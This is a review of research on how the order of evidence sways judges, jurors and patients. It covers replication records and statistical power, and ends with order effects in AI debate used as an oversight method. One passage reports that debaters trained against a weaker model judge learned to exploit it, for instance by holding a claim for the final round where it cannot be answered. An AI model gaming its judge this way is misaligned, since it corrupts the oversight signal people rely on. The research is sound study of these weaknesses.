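Only 11% of the judges replied, although Kuhn and Enescu had expected 30 to 40% based on an earlier survey. They suggested that judges were busy preparing for a reform of criminal sanctions that took effect on 1 January 2007, and that some may have disliked the results of the earlier survey. *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?* (Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues, 2008) argued that the results still apply to Swiss judges in general because the replies came from the regions in roughly the right proportions. But the judges who replied may still have been more careful than their colleagues, or more interested in psychology.

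A low response rate is less of a problem for comparing the orders. The six groups remain comparable as long as the order in the film didn't influence who replied. The number of replies per order ranged from 24 to 42, which is no more variation than expected by chance.

A bigger problem for that comparison is that the researchers sent the same version of the film to every judge in a court, to stop colleagues from discovering the other versions. Judges who work together may share habits, such as how much doubt they think justifies an acquittal, so 35 judges from a handful of courts provide less information than 35 unconnected judges. The p-values and margins were calculated as if the judges were unconnected, so the p-values are too low and the margins too narrow. A few lenient courts could have produced the group with no convictions.

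### Polish lawyers and real case files

Wojciechowski and colleagues took six criminal cases from Polish court files and summarised each in two parts, one incriminating and one exonerating. The 120 participants were 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each read three cases with the incriminating part first and three with it last, then rated the suspect's guilt.

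Wojciechowski and colleagues report a recency effect in every group. The intervals in the table are estimates based on their overall test of order and the group sizes, assuming that ratings varied about equally in each group.

| Group | People | Order gap in rated guilt | Estimated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal training | 40 | 21 points | 15 to 27 |
| Judges | 40 | 14 points | 8 to 20 |
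| Prosecutors | 18 | 12 points | 3 to 21 |
| Defence attorneys | 22 | 8 points | 0 to 16 |

The judges' gap is within the range found in the mock-jury studies, where rated guilt typically shifted by 10 to 15 points between block orders. The effect persisted with real cases, at least in summaries this short.

The gap varied even more between cases, from 0 to 29 points. It was largest for a man who confessed to buying amphetamine and whose powder tested positive in a police field test. The other part of the summary said that a laboratory had found a different substance that was not on the list of banned drugs. The laboratory result should outweigh the field test in either order. But the laboratory test came after the field test, so reversing the parts also put the events out of order, and some readers may have treated whatever they read last as the latest finding. There was no gap in a phone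 theft case, where the two parts disagreed mainly about whether the suspect had an accomplice.

Participants read the booklets unsupervised and returned them about two weeks later, so the researchers could not check that they had read the parts in order. The researchers therefore repeated the task under supervision with 52 psychology students and again found a recency effect.

### Does legal training shrink the effect?

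Wojciechowski and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of a difference between judges and people without legal training, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = .073). The study was too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. The order effect was 7 points smaller among judges, with a margin of error of about ±8 points. A comparison of two groups of 40 can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, which is over half the order effect in the untrained group. The researchers recruited as many legal professionals as they could reach, rather than choosing a sample size that would give the test enough power.

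The study's test also looked for any difference among the four groups, which is a less sensitive way to detect an effect of training than comparing everyone who had it with everyone who did not. The average gap was about 12 points for the 80 legal professionals combined and 21 for the others. That difference of 9 points has an estimated margin of ±7, so training may have reduced the effect by almost half without removing it. This comparison was not planned in advance, which makes it less reliable. The untrained participants were also acquaintances of the first author and were younger on average than the lawyers, so training was not the only difference between the groups.

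A larger study of this kind is possible. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) recruited 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges at Swedish municipal courts to test a different bias, the effect of an eyewitness's previous conviction on his credibility. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference in order gaps would be about ±3 points.

About half of the judges who replied to the Swiss study were lay judges without a law degree. The lay judges convicted more often (p = .01), but Kuhn and Enescu do not report order effects separately for the two groups, so the study adds little evidence on whether legal training changes those effects. Research on doctors is no clearer. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, Bergus and his team found a recency effect when family physicians made a diagnosis, but Heard and her colleagues found no order effect in 2018 when they revisited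 the task with a different layout.

### The evaluation bias

Wojciechowski and colleagues also tested whether rating the first part of a case changes the response to the second. Participants rated the suspect's guilt after each part in half of the cases, and only at the end in the other half. Rating the first part moved the final rating further in the direction of the second part, whether that part was exonerating or incriminating (p = .004). The researchers call this the evaluation bias.

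This bias increases recency. Going by their test statistics, the order gap was about 19 points when participants rated both parts and about 8 points when they rated only once. The difference between these gaps has a margin of about ±7 points. This agrees with the belief-updating experiments in which step-by-step judgment produced more recency. The 8-point gap has an estimated interval of 3 to 13 points, so the bias does not account for the whole order effect.

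The researchers explain the bias with the probability rules of quantum mechanics, without claiming that the brain is a quantum system. In their simplified picture, "guilty" and "innocent" are two lines at right angles, and an arrow represents the judge's state of mind. The probability of answering "guilty" is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the guilty line. Evidence turns the arrow, and answering a question moves it onto the line for that answer.

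Suppose the incriminating part leaves the arrow 20 degrees short of the guilty line, and the exonerating part then turns it 50 degrees, across that line and towards innocence. A judge who gave no rating in between ends up 30 degrees past the line, with a 25% probability of answering "innocent". A judge who answered "guilty" in between starts from the line and ends up 50 degrees past it, with a 59% probability of answering "innocent". But if the incriminating part had left the arrow 20 degrees past the line, the judge who gave no rating would end up 70 degrees past it, with an 88% probability, and the intermediate question would weaken the response rather than strengthen it. The picture alone therefore doesn't predict the direction of the bias, and the full model needs further assumptions.

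The theory also implies that cases with a large evaluation bias should have a large order effect. Across the six cases, the correlation was .84 (p = .03), which the researchers describe as preliminary because there were so few cases. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because chance variation in the gap when participants rated both parts affects both measures. That gap is the measure of the order effect, and the measure of the bias is half the difference between it and the gap with one rating. If the two gaps were unrelated and equally variable, the expected correlation would still be about .71.

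A more ordinary explanation for the bias may be that someone who has already rated the first part takes the second question to be mainly about what is new, even if the instructions ask for an overall judgment. The experiment can't distinguish this from a change in belief.

### Longer trials and group decisions

Neither study varied the length of the trial. The Swiss film lasted 20 minutes, and the Polish participants spent 20 to 50 minutes on a booklet of cases. A real case in Poland can take several years.

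According to Enescu and Kuhn, Pennington found a primacy effect when the second side followed the first immediately, but a recency effect when an overnight recess separated the two sides. Since long trials have many recesses, a primacy effect found in a single short session may not predict even the direction of the effect in a long trial.

A 1938 experiment by Weld and Roff came closer to the length of a real trial. They read out eleven witness statements from a real case and asked for a rating of guilt after each. They found recency in all four orders they tried. The belief-adjustment model predicts a pull towards primacy in a long series, but the frequent ratings may have encouraged recency, or eleven statements may have been too few to produce primacy.

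Group decisions are another gap in the evidence. Enescu and Kuhn asked judges to watch the film alone, and Wojciechowski and colleagues also collected individual ratings. But in some trials, such as those in Poland, judges and jurors vote together on guilt.

Majority voting changes the size of an order effect even without discussion. Suppose each member of a panel of three would favour a side 55% of the time if it spoke last and 45% if it spoke first. If the members vote independently, the majority favours that side 57.5% or 42.5% of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15. In a one-sided case the gap can shrink. If individuals convict at the Swiss rates of 20% with the teacher first and 9% with him last, panels of three would convict about 11% and 2% of the time, which reduces the gap from 11 points to 8.

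Discussion might reduce the effect by reminding people of early evidence they have neglected, or it might reinforce a preference that most already share. The experiment in which jurors discussed the evidence partway through is a poor guide, because the order effect there came from the timing of the discussion. A better test would randomly vary which side speaks last and record each juror's opinion before and after a full deliberation.

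### What happens in actual courts

In most real criminal trials, the prosecution presents its case first. Researchers can't use court records to measure how much the order of the two sides matters, because there is no comparable group of trials in which the defence goes first. Comparing countries with different rules would not solve this, because their laws and judges differ too. The order of witnesses does vary, but lawyers and judges choose it. If cases with a strong final witness end in more convictions, the reason may only be that prosecutors with strong cases save a good witness for last.

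Courts also differ from the experiments in what the judge knows at the start. Polish judges read a file prepared by the prosecutor before the trial, and Wojciechowski and colleagues think this probably gives the judges an initial impression of guilt. Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schünemann in which judges who had read the file convicted more often than judges who had not. The two groups had different amounts of information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order. Polish trials also have no separate presentations by the prosecution and the defence, so the two-part summaries simplify how a judge there receives the evidence.

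The chance to reply may not always help the side that speaks second. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2005) studied the length of the sentences judges impose after hearing both sides' demands. According to Enescu and Kuhn's summary, the prosecution gained from speaking first because the defence built its reply around the prosecution's case, which drew more attention to the incriminating points. Experiments that fix both texts in advance leave out this advantage, so they could overstate how much a defendant benefits from the last word.

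*Best to Be Last* analyses 386,109 decisions by American immigration judges on asylum requests and 20,796 jury decisions from eighteenth-century London. Decisions became more lenient the later they came in a sequence of cases. These results concern the order of cases, so they don't show whether the side that speaks last within a case has an advantage.

Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues proposed that Swiss law should let the accused choose the order in which the court hears the evidence. Their results don't suggest a simple rule for making that choice, since one defence witness helped most at the end and the other at the beginning. The reform wouldn't produce a natural experiment either, because defendants who chose different orders would probably also have different cases.

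## Which findings have been repeated and which have not

A direct replication repeats the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same claim with different ones. The original result looks doubtful if a direct replication fails, but a conceptual replication may fail because the effect depends on something the second team changed. Almost all the repeated tests of order effects are conceptual, which is one reason experiments that disagree are hard to reconcile.

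### Six claims and their later tests

| Claim | Source of the claim | Later tests | Kind of test | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side presented first generally persuades more | Lund (1925) | Cromwell (1950), Hovland and Mandell (1957) | Hovland and Mandell's was close to direct | No. Cromwell and most of Hovland and Mandell's groups found recency |
| People who judge two opposing blocks at once favour the last | Wilson and Miller (1968) | Johnson (1970), Engel and colleagues, Maegherman and colleagues, Wojciechowski and colleagues | Conceptual | Mostly. Johnson found no order effect |
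| Recency fades if the judgment waits a week | Miller and Campbell (1959) | Wilson and Miller, Johnson | Wilson and Miller's was close to direct | Yes, in one good test |
| A gap between the two sides strengthens recency | Miller and Campbell | Wilson and Miller, Pennington (1982) | Close to direct, then conceptual | Unsettled. Wilson and Miller found no boost, but Pennington found recency after an overnight recess |
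| Step-by-step judgment produces recency | Anderson (1959) | Furnham (1986), Kerstholt and Jackson (1998), Qiao and Lagnado | Conceptual | Yes, with exceptions |
| One judgment at the end produces primacy | Experiments with adjectives and numbers | Kerstholt and Jackson, Engel and colleagues, Qiao and Lagnado | Conceptual | Rarely, when the material is a legal case |

Lund's law of primacy has the worst replication record. Two recent teams predicted primacy, preregistered that prediction, and found recency instead. Maegherman and colleagues found it with their law students. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* reports the other study, in which undergraduates and academics judged a finding from a small first study and a larger second study that contradicted it. Participants gave more weight to the last result, and an unsuccessful replication reduced their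 trust in an effect more than an unsuccessful first experiment did. Results like these are stronger evidence than the same results from a team that predicted recency, because the researchers had no reason to steer the analysis towards what they found.

Primacy still occurs in some legal experiments. Tetlock (1983), cited by Qiao and Lagnado, found it when the evidence suggesting guilt came first. Marksteiner and colleagues (2011), cited by Wojciechowski and colleagues, found that people who began with the hypothesis that a suspect was guilty rated incriminating evidence as more reliable than exonerating evidence. These results suggest that first impressions can prevail under some conditions, but no one has shown that they usually do.

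The claims about delay depend heavily on a single recording, the vaporizer trial. Wilson and Miller reused it, and their experiment is the closest thing to a direct replication in the literature on timing. Their results still differed from Miller and Campbell's when the two sides were heard back to back, so neither experiment deserves much confidence alone. Most modern experiments ask for a judgment immediately, so a court that waited a week hoping to remove the recency effect would be relying mainly on a 1968 experiment with students.

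The step-by-step claim has held up much better. Different teams found this recency over more than 60 years, and it reappeared when Liekefett and Becker repeated their homeopathy experiment with a registered hypothesis. Exceptions include Stone's mock jurors, who showed primacy. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) tried several versions of step-by-step judgment with evidence about an invented crime. According to Wojciechowski and colleagues, the more often people had to judge guilt along the way, the less likely they were to change their initial belief about the suspect. Asking one question between two opposing cases may therefore make people more responsive to the second case, while asking many may make them less likely to change their minds. The difference matters for any procedure that asks a judge for running scores, but nobody has tested both arrangements on the same material.

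A few teams repeated their own experiments. Wojciechowski and colleagues did so under supervision, and *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* reports a second version of its first study. These repeats help rule out chance results, but they are less likely to reveal a quirk in the materials or procedure, because the same team is likely to carry it over.

### A medical finding that did not reappear

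The clearest case of a team re-examining an earlier order effect and not finding it comes from medicine. In *Understanding the effect of information presentation order and orientation on information search*, Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) re-examined a 2002 study in which Bergus, Levin and Elstein asked patients about a treatment. In their review, Wojciechowski and colleagues mix up that study with one from 1998, in which George Bergus and his colleagues gave family physicians a diagnosis task.

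Bergus, Levin and Elstein asked patients in a physician's waiting room how favourably they viewed taking aspirin to reduce the risk of stroke. The patients then learned about the benefit and the risks, in one order or the other, and rated the treatment again. On a 100-point scale, ratings fell by 10.9 points when the risks came last and by 5.2 points when the benefit came last (p = .02). The difference was only 5.7 points, but patients who heard the benefit last were more than twice as likely to consent to the treatment. In this study, order mattered only for aspirin, a low-risk treatment. Ubel and colleagues (2010) later found a similar recency effect in a randomised trial among women at high risk of breast cancer who were learning about the drug tamoxifen.

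Heard and colleagues gave students at the University of Essex four invented medical situations involving only low-risk treatments, including aspirin. For each treatment, the students saw three benefits and three risks in a table, side by side or one above the other. They then answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. The first study had 108 students. The second had 44 and also tracked their eye movements.

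The students' evaluations showed no consistent effect of order. In the first study, the test that combined all four situations gave p = .504. For aspirin, the only treatment the two teams shared, the p-values were .257 in the first study and .403 in the second. Order made a significant difference only for an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug, and only in the first study (p = .006, compared with p = .571 in the second).

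A single treatment in the first study had about 54 students per order, which leaves a margin of about ±0.38 on d. That is too wide to exclude an effect as large as the one Maegherman and colleagues found. The combined test is more informative. If its roughly 420 evaluations were independent, d would be about 0.06, with a margin of about ±0.19. An effect of 0.4 across all four treatments is therefore unlikely, but one of 0.2 is still possible.

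Heard and colleagues suggest three reasons for the discrepancy:

- They gave the risks and the benefits the same number of items and about the same number of words. Bergus and his colleagues had one sentence on the benefit and four side effects, which may have exaggerated the effect of order.
- The patients gave an opinion before they read anything. This may have encouraged them to update step by step, while the students answered only after seeing everything.
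- Six short items may be few enough for someone to hold in mind together.

The second reason fits the belief-adjustment model, but the model predicts primacy when people judge short, simple material once, at the end, and the students didn't clearly show primacy either. Heard and colleagues think that people without a prior opinion anchor on the first item, which would lead to middling evaluations in both orders.

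The layout also differed. Students had a table and could look back, while the patients received the information in a fixed sequence. Eye-tracking data rule out the simplest explanation based on layout, that students read in an order of their own. They mostly read one block and then the other, starting at the top or on the left. When the benefits came first, they spent about half their reading time on each block, but when the risks came first, they spent about 60% of it on the risks.

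This habit could have hidden some recency. With reading order and switching held constant, students who spent more of their time on the benefits gave slightly better evaluations, by about 0.02 points on the 7-point scale for each percentage point of time. Spending 10 percentage points less time on the benefits would therefore lower an evaluation by about 0.2 points. Putting the risks first would lower evaluations of the treatment slightly through this habit, which favours primacy. The relationship is small and comes from 44 people, though. Heard and colleagues expect a larger effect in longer and more complicated tables, which they did not test.

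One conceptual replication of Bergus's recency effect agrees with it. Another does not, but it changed the participants, the format, the length of the lists and the timing of the questions. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* recommends a time-reversal heuristic for integrating results like these, which means imagining the studies in the opposite order to avoid treating the latest one as decisive. If the table experiment had come first and found nothing, and a later team had found recency in patients who heard the information in sequence, most people would probably conclude that the format matters, not that one team had refuted the other.

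### What the replication records hold

The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a volunteer project, keeps a library that links original studies to later attempts to repeat them. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* counts a study as a replication if the researchers state their aim to replicate before reporting their results, name a specific target study, and test one of its central claims. Conceptual replications that meet these conditions also count.

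Most of the classic work on order effects is missing from the library. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1960s* does not include Insko (1964), Wilson and Miller (1968) or Stone (1969). FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s* omits Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972), *Studies published in the 1980s* omits Pennington (1982), and *Studies published in the 1990s* omits Hogarth and Einhorn (1992). The library has no entries from the 1920s, so Lund's study is missing too.

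These absences are weak evidence that nobody has tried a replication. FORRT warns that its coverage is incomplete and uneven, and it is thinnest for the decades that matter here. According to FORRT's *Browse by decade of publication*, the library holds about 4,400 original studies, fewer than 100 of them from before 1980. The entry rules also exclude most of the later tests in the table of six claims, because a team that runs a new experiment on evidence order and compares its result with earlier ones hasn't necessarily set out to replicate a particular study.

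FORRT's library does cover some findings that explanations of order effects depend on. The claim that people who enjoy effortful thinking favour the first side draws on research into how that trait affects persuasion. The library lists one replication of a 1983 study of this by Cacioppo and colleagues, with mixed results. It also lists one successful replication of Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 measurements of anchoring, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate.

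A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments statistically, would give the best estimate of the average order effect. A registered report carried out in several laboratories at once would be stronger still, because a journal reviews the design and accepts the paper before the results exist. Qiao and Lagnado's 2025 review of the legal experiments mentions neither kind of study on order effects, though one could exist outside the work they cite. For now, an estimate of the average has to come from individual experiments.

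### Why published sizes probably run high

Individual experiments tend to overestimate an effect when they are small and when significant results are more likely to be published.

If a side's true win rate is 55% when it speaks last and 45% when it speaks first, an experiment needs about 390 people per order, or 780 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). With n people in each order, the standard error of the observed gap is √(0.495/n), where 0.495 is 0.55 × 0.45 added once for each order. The observed gap is statistically significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors to give an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.8 × √(0.495/n) gives n = 2.8² × 0.495 / 0.10² ≈ 388.

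Engel and colleagues' second experiment, one of the larger ones, had 89 people in one block order and 119 in the other. The next table shows what happens in smaller experiments if the true gap is 10 points.

| People per order | Chance of a significant result | Smallest gap that is significant | Average gap among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14% | 22 points | 28 points |
| 70 | 22% | 17 points | 21 points |
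| 100 | 30% | 14 points | 18 points |
| 390 | 80% | 7 points | 11 points |

With 70 people per order, most experiments would miss the effect, and those that found it would report that order moves verdicts by about 20 points, about twice the true effect. The failures would not be evidence that order has no effect. Experiments of this size could produce much of the disagreement over whether order changes verdicts, even if the true gap were the same in all of them.

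Detecting an effect of the same size takes fewer people with ratings than with verdicts. A 10-point gap in evenly split verdicts corresponds to a d of about 0.25, which takes about 250 people per order to detect with ratings, but few experiments have that many. Halving the true gap roughly quadruples the number needed, so detecting a 5-point gap in verdicts would take almost 1,600 people per order.

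Most experiments also measure several outcomes. A mock-jury study may record the probability of guilt, the verdict, confidence in the verdict and the importance of each item of evidence. If order affected none of these and the measures were independent, five tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. Measures in the same study are usually related, which lowers that figure, but choosing which groups to combine and which participants to exclude can raise it.

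In Heard and colleagues' first study, the order effect for the ACE inhibitor was about d = 0.55, larger than the effect in Maegherman and colleagues' experiment. If Heard and colleagues had tested only that drug, they would probably have published a sizeable order effect. But they tested four treatments in each of two studies, and if order has no effect, eight independent tests have about a 5% chance of producing at least one p-value as low as .006. The ACE inhibitor result could be due to chance, or order may matter for some treatments. The second study cannot settle this, because its margin of error on d for a single treatment was about ±0.6.

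Selective publication makes the problem worse, because researchers often leave null results unpublished and journals often prefer significant ones. *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success* (Grens) describes a large project that repeated 21 psychology experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The new results agreed with the original conclusions 62% of the time, and even then the effects were smaller on average. The project didn't measure how inflated published order effects are, but experiments on order effects have the features that usually cause inflation.

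Publication bias works differently here than in most fields, because both primacy and recency effects are publishable. If order had no effect and only significant results were published, the literature would contain sizeable effects in both directions, and readers would look for conditions that explained the difference. The persuasion research of the 1950s and 1960s looks uncomfortably like this pattern.

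Of the ten mock-jury experiments that showed a clear direction in the earlier comparison, eight found recency and two found primacy. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 11% of the time. Adding the legal experiments by Weld and Roff, Anderson, Furnham, Wojciechowski and colleagues, and Qiao and Lagnado brings the count to 13 of 15 for recency, which would occur less than 1% of the time on the same assumption. The count is crude because it leaves out studies with mixed results and includes several experiments that used step-by-step judgment. But selection for significant results does not by itself favour recency over primacy, so it can't easily explain the imbalance. The direction of the average effect is therefore better established than its size.

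### Order effects beside other influences on judgment

Two benchmarks help show whether the published order effects are large. The first comes from persuasion research, where Weber and Popova (2012) collected 206 effect sizes from meta-analyses and found a median correlation of 0.11, or a d of about 0.22. These meta-analyses draw on many experiments, so the median is a reasonable guide to the effect of a typical persuasive technique.

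The second comes from research on anchoring in legal decisions. For example, a plaintiff who demands more money tends to receive more, even when the evidence is the same. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 93 effect sizes from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average effect was d = 0.58 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.73) in studies with a control group and 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) in studies without one.

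The second anchoring figure is the fairer comparison for an order gap because both are differences between two opposite conditions. Researchers without a control group can only compare one anchor with another, usually a high one with a low one, so the difference includes the pull in both directions.

| Effect | d | Equivalent verdict gap in an evenly split case |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Miller, judged a week later | about 0.06 | 2 points |
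| Qiao and Lagnado, one judgment after each set | about 0.2 | 8 points |
| **Median persuasion effect** | 0.22 | 9 points |
| Maegherman and colleagues | 0.42 | 17 points |
| Engel and colleagues, second experiment, ratings | 0.4 to 0.6 | 16 to 24 points |
| **Anchoring, against a control group** | 0.58 | 23 points |
| Qiao and Lagnado, step by step | about 0.8 | 31 points |
| **Anchoring, without a control group** | 0.91 | 35 points |
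| Wilson and Miller, judged at once | 1.0 to 1.1 | 38 to 42 points |

The last column only puts the effects on a common scale. Anchoring studies measure sums of money or prison terms, and the law students were not evenly split over their verdict.

An immediate order effect of 0.4 to 0.6 is about twice the median persuasion effect and about half the anchoring effect in studies without a control group. The real difference between order and persuasion effects is probably smaller, because the persuasion figure comes from many studies and the order effects come from single small ones. The anchoring figures may also be too high, as Bystranowski and colleagues found some evidence of publication bias.

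The largest order effects in the table come from groups of about 40 people, and the two smallest come from groups of about the same size, so small samples can't be the whole explanation, though chance can easily produce a large effect in groups that small. The large effects appeared when people judged immediately or step by step, and the small ones appeared when people judged after a delay or judged each set as a whole.

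For a judge who hears two opposing blocks and gives a single opinion immediately afterward, a recency effect of d = 0.2 to 0.5 seems a reasonable guess. This range allows for the experiments that found little or no recency, and for some inflation in those that found it. In an evenly split case, the share of verdicts for a given side would differ by 8 to 20 percentage points between the two orders. An effect at the lower end is no larger than that of a typical persuasive technique, and most of the existing experiments could not reliably detect it.

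## Order effects measured in AI debates and in AI judges

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If developers train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, they reward whatever wins, which might include a favourable speaking position.

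### How debates handle speaking order

In every round of a sequential debate, debater B reads debater A's speech before writing its own. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round's speech having seen only the earlier rounds. The simultaneous format removes B's extra chance to reply but not the effect of reading order, because the judge still reads one speech before the other.

A three-round debate runs A, B, A, B, A, B in either format. Interleaving the sides this way should produce a smaller order gap than giving each side one long block, but the same debater always comes last.

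When speeches are simultaneous, neither answers the other within a round, so researchers can show them to the judge in either order. They cannot swap sequential speeches, because the judge would then read a reply before the speech it answers. They have to rerun the debate with the other side opening, which produces new arguments.

The early experiments mostly used the simultaneous format. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debaters read a text that the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had stronger models debate before weaker judges, and prepared a second version of each debate with A's and B's answers swapped. Zachary Kenton and colleagues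 (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no hidden text. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, all three teams used simultaneous speeches and swapped them.

Swapping the order of the two sides keeps the order effect from biasing comparisons between debate and other methods, but it also hides the effect. Suppose a judge would be right 80% of the time on the arguments alone, but lets position decide one debate in five. Across both orders, position favors the correct side half the time, so the judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. The order effect then looks like ordinary error unless researchers split the verdicts by position.

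Later, researchers trained models to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues (2024) had a model practise against itself, which made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. For example, a debater that always speaks last could learn to save a claim for the final round, when nobody can answer it.

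### A human order gap from four detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the only published paper that reports an order gap for people judging AI debates. The researchers turned four short detective stories into debates in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the story, and chose a side at the end. Each debate had six speeches (two openings, two arguments and two rebuttals), and side A always spoke first.

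People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. This order gap of about −22 points (95% interval −32 to −12) is a primacy effect. The experiment mainly tested rhetorical tricks, which appeared in some of the debates. Among the 72 people who read debates without tricks, the gap was −43 points (75% when the accuser spoke first, 32% when the accuser spoke second).

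Liu and colleagues had the culprit's accuser go first in two stories and second in the other two, and they argue that position was therefore not confounded with anything else. But they never changed the order within a story, so any difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories is counted as an effect of order.

The stories did differ in difficulty. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. The last two had the same speaking order but were still 22 points apart, as much as the whole order gap. If two of the four stories were picked at random to put the culprit's accuser first, they would be the two easiest one time in six. That one-in-six chance is a better guide to the strength of this evidence than the reported p < .001, which was calculated as if the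 369 people had read unrelated cases.

A related result has the same problem. People chose the side that used the rhetorical tricks 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The tricks appeared equally often on each side of each story, so this difference is only another measure of people's preference for side A.

There are still reasons to think some of the primacy is real. The first speaker introduced the case to readers who knew nothing about it, and in mock trials an early opening statement helped the defence. The belief-adjustment model also predicts primacy when people judge a short, simple case once at the end. And the second speaker had less chance to reply than in a live debate, because the researchers wrote each rebuttal against a planned summary of the opponent's claim, not the opponent's actual words. But alternating speeches should shrink an order gap,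 and −43 points would be larger than the gap in any of the mock-jury experiments with two full blocks of evidence.

Rerunning the four debates with the speaking order reversed would settle whether order affected the results. About 100 people per order would be enough to detect a 20-point gap.

### Two human experiments that average over order

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds. In each round, debater A spoke first, then debater B, then the judge, who could ask questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates. The main results do not separate debates where A argued the correct side from those where B did.

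Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used simultaneous speeches because their earlier experiment suggested that the sequential format favours the second speaker. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers prepared each debate in both printed orders. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Initial accuracy was below 50% partly because the researchers had recruited about equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about the general topic.

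The percentages imply 92 judges in that condition. Even if the researchers had split the verdicts by position, the margin of error on the order gap would have been about ±20 points, so they would probably have missed a gap of 10 points.

The same experiment had panels of model judges discuss debates, and the researchers controlled order more carefully there. They randomised which judges held the correct initial belief, and reversed the order of the judges' comments in the second round so that each judge had the same average position. A reader who favours the latest comment would still favour the judge who comments last in that round, so the randomisation is the more important safeguard.

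### The second speaker's advantage with a model judge

Carro and colleagues ran the clearest test of the sequential format in a 2025 experiment. They had GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each of the six pairings debated every question twice, for 290 debates per pairing.

The second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. With 290 debates, a result is significant only if the second speaker wins about 56% or more. Each model opened about half the debates, so a 56% share corresponds to an order gap of 12 points. The gaps in those five pairings were probably larger, since the second speaker's win counts were far above what chance would produce.

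The exception was GPT-o3, the strongest debater, against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weakest. This is consistent with order mattering most in close contests, since a much better debater will win from either position, but it is only one pairing.

Part of the second speaker's advantage may have come from the choice of sides. Before each sequential debate, one model chose a side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own views. The models often switched to the side the described judge would like, but the real judge had no such personality. It picked the same side of a question 85.9% of the time, regardless of which model defended it. A model that switched therefore probably often defended the side the real judge was less likely to pick. If the model that chose also spoke first, as the description of the procedure suggests, the second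 speaker would have won more often even without an order effect.

| Experiment | Judge | Format | What the researchers did about order | Order effect in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Both sides argue in each round, A printed before B | Not stated in the main text | Not separated |
| Carro and colleagues (2025), sequential | Claude 3.5 Haiku | B replies to A | Each model opened half the debates | Recency in five of six pairings |
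| Carro and colleagues (2025), simultaneous | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same-round speeches independent | Printed both ways | Averaged out |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | People and models | Same-round speeches independent | Printed both ways | Averaged out |
| Liu and colleagues | People | A always first | Culprit's accuser first in two stories of four | Primacy, mixed with story difficulty |

### How far apart the debaters were

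The size of an order effect has to be compared with differences in skill between debaters. The 2025 experiment measured those differences with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, a debater rated D points above its opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of debates.

In simultaneous debates, GPT-o3 was rated +110.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were rated below zero. The 98-point difference between the top two implies that GPT-o3 would win about 64% of their debates. A second speaker who wins 56% of debates against an equal opponent has an advantage of about 42 points, somewhat less than half that difference.

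GPT-o3's overall win rate was above 70%, but this probably overstates its advantage. The significance tests excluded ties, leaving 185 decisive results out of a possible 870 (six pairings on 145 questions). In the other cases, the same side seems to have won whichever model defended it, so the two models won equally often. If the 70% applies only to decisive results, and these were about as common in GPT-o3's debates as elsewhere, its share of all verdicts would be roughly 54%. In most pairings, the difference in skill would then be smaller than the second speaker's advantage.

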